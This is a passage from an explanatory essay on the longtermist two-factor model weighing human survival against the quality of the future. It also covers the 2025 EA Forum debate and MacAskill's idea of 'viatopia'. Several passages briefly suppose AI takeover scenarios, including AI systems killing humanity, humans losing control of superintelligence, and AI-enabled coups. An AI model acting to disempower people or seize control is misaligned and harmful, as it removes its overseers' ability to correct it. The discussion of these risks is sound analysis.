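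The trillion-dollar figure is doubtful. In a March 2025 online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, one participant objected that the value of a statistical life reflects a government's wish to avoid blame, not what the public wants. The host, Toby Tremlett, objected that officials use that value for far smaller trade-offs, so it is weak evidence of how much a country would pay to prevent the end of the world. But the argument for neglectedness requires only that people care more about survival than about the quality of the distant future, and they clearly do.

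Work on the future's quality is less clearly neglected. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), one reader observed that environmentalists, libertarians and practically every other political movement want to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years. MacAskill and Trammell similarly say that many people work against autocracy but very few study how someone could use AI to carry out a military coup.

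The same lack of demand makes work on better futures harder. Warning people about a danger they already want to avoid is easier than persuading them to care about something new. Some people will also resist; for example, those who profit from AI systems may oppose giving those systems welfare rights, even if the systems deserve them.

Survival work also has more technical fixes that one organisation can carry out alone. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or fund research on AI alignment, whereas rules about digital minds or the ownership of space need governments to agree. Some of these questions may not become urgent until AI systems can do most of the thinking about them, so early work could turn out to be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell reply that such work can still be very valuable even after a 90% discount for this reason. They also admit that it may take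 years to produce results. In August 2025, they thought the work looked better if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) was at least three years away.

MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position. It is the reason he doesn't confidently rank flourishing above survival.

MacAskill and Trammell draw the most encouragement from the history of AI safety. A decade earlier, they doubted that anyone could do much about an AI takeover, and people who worried about one had almost nowhere to work or donate apart from two small institutes. Researchers then identified better approaches, and new organisations put them into practice. MacAskill and Trammell expect that work on better futures could develop in the same way.

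This is some evidence that early pessimism can be wrong, but AI takeover is a survival problem, and fear of disaster helped the field grow. People who want to govern distant galaxies well can't rely on that fear. The stronger argument for better-futures work is that hardly anyone has tried it, so people know little about how tractable it is, and it makes sense to spend a modest amount finding out. The work also covers many separate topics, and it would be surprising if all of them were hopeless.

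### Which worlds get saved

Using the product *S* × *F* assumes that a world saved by someone's efforts is like the average surviving world. Trammell argued in a 2018 essay, *Which World Gets Saved*, that it probably isn't. People are most likely to prevent a catastrophe in a world where catastrophes are likely, and such a world is probably badly run in other ways too.

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, *F* is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, *F* is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, *F* is 10% and the risk is 20%. Suppose people learn that a catastrophe would have happened if they hadn't prevented it. The badly run state contributes 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 to the total probability of catastrophe, and the well-run state contributes 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. The chance that they live in the badly run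 state is therefore 0.19 / 0.20, or 95%, and the future they have saved is worth only

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Preventing the catastrophe did about a fifth as much good as we would expect from the average. The gap is a little wider than that because well-run worlds are more likely to survive, so a typical surviving world in this example has an *F* of about 12%, not 10%.

The size of the correction depends on the project. The 1.9% figure applies when a project removes the same fraction of the risk in both states, because most of the risk is in the badly run one. A project that works only in the badly run state saves a future worth just 1%. Some risks, such as an asteroid strike, don't depend on how well people govern themselves. If a project cuts the risk by the same number of percentage points in both states, its success is no evidence about which state people are in, so the average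 of 10% is the right figure.

Risk and value could also rise together. If AI systems can do much more with the same computing power than people now realise, AI advances faster, which makes a takeover more likely. A civilisation that keeps control of those systems could also produce more value with them, so preventing a takeover would save an unusually good future. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is weaker, though they call the matter debatable.

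Survival work would also achieve less if something else took humanity's place. MacAskill and Trammell think that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation. They put the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about even. In the Tremlett symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen was more doubtful that another species would develop a civilisation, because evolution may not tend to produce cultures that build on themselves over generations, as human culture does.

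Aliens also lower *F* if value measures the difference humanity makes. Suppose they would use everything we left, do as much good per galaxy as we can expect to, and split it evenly with us if we survived. Humanity would then displace half of what the aliens would have achieved. If our future would be worth 0.1 without aliens, the difference we make falls to 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The difference made by a best feasible future falls only from 1 to 0.95, so *F* drops from 10% to about 5%.

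### Whether improvements would last

Extinction is permanent, whereas laws and values change. In the same Tremlett symposium, Mogensen worried that attempts to steer humanity towards the best futures would "wash out". A reform might improve the next century but have no effect a million years later. He thought better-futures work probably depends on some lock-in event happening fairly soon, which would allow earlier improvements to last.

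MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely" than extinction, and named two ways it could happen. Advanced AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely, perhaps under rulers who never die. Or, once groups have settled different star systems, each might be able to defend its own against any attacker, which would make the original division permanent. In either case, an improvement that doesn't itself last could still have a permanent effect by influencing the decisions people make when the lock-in happens. Mogensen's instinct was still that extinction is at least as likely.

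They may have been comparing different things. MacAskill counted only the loss of all Earth-originating intelligent life, with no chance of its evolving again, and put the probability of that happening this century at perhaps 1–5%. This excludes a takeover by AI systems that kill everyone and build their own civilisation. Lock-in could easily be more likely than extinction in this narrow sense but less likely than all the disasters that survival work tries to prevent combined.

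Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists other possible mechanisms, including a worldwide concentration of power, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to alter their own minds permanently. MacAskill isn't very confident that these will happen. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, and he expects most of that fall to come from causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

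The estimate concerns how much will become settled, not how much anyone can influence for the better. A coin toss that decided the fate of a galaxy would settle a great deal, but nobody could steer the result. One critic of MacAskill's series makes this point about immortality. Immortal rulers would shape the future for a very long time, but they might learn from their mistakes better than mortals do, so it is hard to say whether preventing immortality would help.

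At *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, a project that would raise *F* by one percentage point and has a one in eight chance of lasting is worth as much as a certain one-point rise in *S*. If the chance of lasting is one in a thousand, the project would have to raise *F* by 125 points to match it, which is impossible. Better-futures work can therefore compete with survival work despite considerable doubt about lock-in, but only if lock-in has a realistic chance of happening.

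### Security beyond this century

Humanity could survive until 2100 and die out in 2200. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.2% a year, our descendants would have practically no chance of lasting 100,000 years. One reader objected that people who care about the long run therefore need what Ord calls existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The reader added that humanity may be much further from reaching that state than from surviving the century.

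MacAskill's first reply was that later risks affect both kinds of work equally. If *L* is the chance that humanity lasts for the long term after this century, the future is worth *S* × *L* × *F*. A low *L* shrinks the gain from raising *S* and the gain from raising *F* in the same proportion, so the ratio between them is still 36.

That answers the objection for *S* and *F*, but people could also work on *L*. With *S* at 0.8, *L* at 0.5 and *F* at 0.1, eliminating this century's risk would gain 1% of the best feasible value, eliminating later risk would gain 4%, and achieving full flourishing would gain 36%. If *L* were 0.01, the gains would be 0.02%, 8% and 0.7%, so long-term security would be by far the largest problem.

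MacAskill thinks *L* is fairly high. He quotes Carl Shulman's argument that, if humanity gets through the next few centuries, technology could protect it from natural disasters and engineered diseases, settlements in space could survive a disaster elsewhere, and AI systems could enforce treaties for billions of years. Even a better-than-even chance of reaching such a state would give civilisation a very long life expectancy. He adds that work to raise *L* would mostly look like work on flourishing, because it would involve making human decisions wiser. Space settlement is a possible counterexample, since it might make humanity safer without making it wiser. But settlement this century could also lock in who owns the universe before anybody has thought about it, so it might raise *L* and lower *F*.

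### Missing the target, and avoiding the worst

If humanity will probably miss a near-best future whatever it does, trying for one may seem a poor plan. The reader who preferred improving the ship to steering for a small island asked Moorhouse why people shouldn't look for very good futures that are easier to reach. Moorhouse agreed that people shouldn't simply maximise the chance of a great future. For instance, giving all power to one person who seems wise might slightly raise that chance while making most outcomes worse.

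The two-factor model doesn't favour such a gamble, because every improvement raises *F*. Suppose a surviving humanity has a 5% chance of a future worth 1 and a 95% chance of one worth 0.05. Moving one percentage point of probability from the second future to the first raises *F* by 0.0095. Raising the second future's value from 0.05 to 0.06 has the same effect. The case for working on flourishing therefore doesn't depend on aiming at the best possible world, and the modest improvement will often be easier.

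Moorhouse hopes that both approaches will recommend much the same things, since an extreme concentration of power looks bad on either. But they can conflict. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus describes a choice between improving society from where it stands and heading in a different direction towards something better still. A society that has to get worse first may never reach the better state.

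Other critics think that avoiding terrible futures should come before either survival or excellence. This view is compatible with the model, which counts futures worse than extinction under flourishing, but it changes what work on flourishing should prioritize. Moving one percentage point of probability from a future worth −1 to one worth 0.05 raises expected value by 0.0105, slightly more than the 0.0095 gained by moving a point from 0.05 to 1. If the bad future is worth −10, the gain is about 0.1, roughly ten times as much.

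MacAskill takes such risks seriously but currently suspects that making good futures better is the higher priority. In draft work, he gives suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of comparable happiness. He also expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create terrible ones, and thinks the risk of astronomical suffering is hard to reduce. His critics needn't share these last two views, which are judgements about the world. Someone who thinks they are wrong could even estimate that *F* is negative, in which case raising *S* would do harm.

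### Agreement and the 2025 debate

Rivals can cooperate more easily on survival than on what to do afterwards. In the Tremlett symposium, a participant said that the broader coalition for survival makes that work more tractable and leaves work on values more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this description and judged that neglectedness mattered more. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, offered what he called a cynical view: most attempts to change humanity's trajectory are long-term power grabs by people with particular values. If so, they face strong competition from everyone else who wants power.

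In Tremlett's thread, Ozzie Gooen worried that the competition could be close to zero-sum. If utilitarians secure an extra 5% of the universe, other people lose that share, and encouraging every group to think this way could start a struggle that leaves them all worse off. This is a good objection to promoting one's own values, but it is weaker against reforms that many groups would accept without knowing who will benefit, such as limits on how much power one person can hold.

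The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a debate from 17 to 23 March 2025 on the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ...". Users marked their position on a line between strong disagreement and strong agreement, and many attached comments that show how they voted. In a sample of 21 commenters, 15 disagreed with the statement and 6 agreed, but commenters may not be typical of voters.

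The vote would be hard to interpret in any case, because two people could support the same project and vote on opposite sides, depending on whether they used Tremlett's definitions. Tremlett defined "our" extinction as the extinction of all intelligent life that originated on Earth. If AI systems killed every human and then built a civilisation, that would not be extinction, so most work on AI safety would count as improving the futures in which "we" survive. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the statement partly for this reason. William Kiely thought the definition was so far from ordinary usage that he ignored it and voted in favour.

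Those who favoured work on preventing extinction mostly did so because they thought it was more tractable. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another participant wanted to see examples of work from 20 years ago that had aimed at the future and still made a difference.

Michael St Jules argued for prioritizing better futures on the view that only benefits to people who will exist anyway matter. On this view, preventing extinction saves the billions of people who would otherwise die, whereas improving the future could help a vastly larger number of beings who will live if humanity survives. MacAskill objected in the Tremlett symposium that almost anything we do changes who those beings will be, so improving the future doesn't make particular individuals better off. St Jules answered that some versions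 of the view still imply that it is better for a happier person to exist than a different, less happy one, but don't imply that creating either is good.

A contributor to EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* complained that the question had little practical use, because few projects affect only one factor. Another post argued that activities with mixed purposes have the most leverage. The model can be applied to projects that affect both factors. Suppose better cooperation between governments raises *S* from 0.80 to 0.81 and *F* from 0.10 to 0.105. Expected value rises from 0.08 to about 0.085, and around four-fifths of the gain comes from *F*. People might think of this as survival work and choose how to do it without considering its effect on *F*.

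### Viatopia

MacAskill's preferred goal is "viatopia", a society that can work out what future to aim for. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as an intermediate state on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A society could become richer, safer and better at reasoning before it settles on a final goal.

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. In the model, this means *S* × *F* must be at least 0.5 from that point on, so neither factor can be below 0.5. A society that was certain to survive but had an *F* of 0.1 would not qualify.

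The definition has odd results. A society with equal chances of extinction and a best feasible future would barely qualify as a viatopia, although MacAskill's own list of desirable features includes a very low risk of catastrophe. Someone who scores common-sense utopia at 0.8 would have to call it a viatopia even after lock-in, when it could no longer change course. The looser description, a society able to guide itself to near-best outcomes, seems closer to what he wants.

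Ord's existential security is part of this goal but doesn't guarantee the rest. For example, a permanent dictatorship might protect its people from every outside danger. In *The Precipice*, Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and then begin a "long reflection", in which people debate what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has also promoted that idea. He now treats it as one possible form of viatopia and thinks the reflection might not take long if superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) did much of the thinking.

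In 2024, Cotton-Barratt proposed a related target that he called good reflective governance. The name emphasizes how a society makes its decisions, whereas MacAskill's formal definition concerns only how good the results are likely to be. Poor decision-making could in principle lead to a good future by luck, but someone choosing what to work on can judge institutions far more easily than they can estimate the expected value of the next billion years.

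Forethought contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found those ideals appalling. Supporters of piecemeal reform, which Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks piecemeal reform gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, for example on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

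He suggests that there are "societal primary goods", things a society would want whatever its aims, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. He also wants society to keep many futures possible and to arrange public debate so that better arguments win.

Readers of MacAskill's essay questioned whether this avoids the problems of utopianism. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The best answer is MacAskill's example of a teenager, who can know that education is useful without knowing what career to choose. But this answer works only for goods that almost everyone agrees on. Wei Dai observed that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society can't simply arrange for the better ones to win. He thought it might need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy. A third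 reader asked when aiming for viatopia would lead to different choices from piecemeal reform, since both involve pursuing wealth, peace and knowledge.

In another reply, Tristan Katz thought the priority should be to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe, and worried that a positive vision might obscure the danger. MacAskill's wider proposals do include slowing the rapid growth in AI capabilities that he expects.

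### What people could do now

Several proposals in MacAskill's series would keep options open, such as preventing anyone from using advanced AI to establish an autocracy and making important commitments explicitly temporary. Others try to improve the decisions that could last, through rules for projects that build superintelligence, rights for AI systems, space governance, and AI tools that help people deliberate.

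MacAskill and Trammell suggest starting with smaller versions of the later problems. Countries will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for star systems. AI companies already choose what values to give their models. MacAskill and Trammell would like those values to lead superintelligent AI to help people towards viatopia if people keep control of it, and to produce a good future even if they lose control. Work on the second goal doesn't change the chance of losing control, but it makes the result less bad.

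Interest in these ideas has grown. The EA Forum held a Better Futures Highlight Week in April 2026, for which it republished Forethought's case for the two-factor model. Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, ranks extreme concentration of power as its second most important problem and named Forethought's research as a main influence on the ranking. As more people take up this work, it becomes less neglected and each additional person adds less.

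An individual's choice may depend more on skills than on the ratio. MacAskill and Trammell want substantial work on both survival and flourishing, and think personal fit will often decide which a person should choose. Better-futures research suits people who can work on badly defined questions and take unusual moral ideas seriously. Many others would do more good in an established field such as preventing pandemics, or by building skills and savings until there are more organisations to join.
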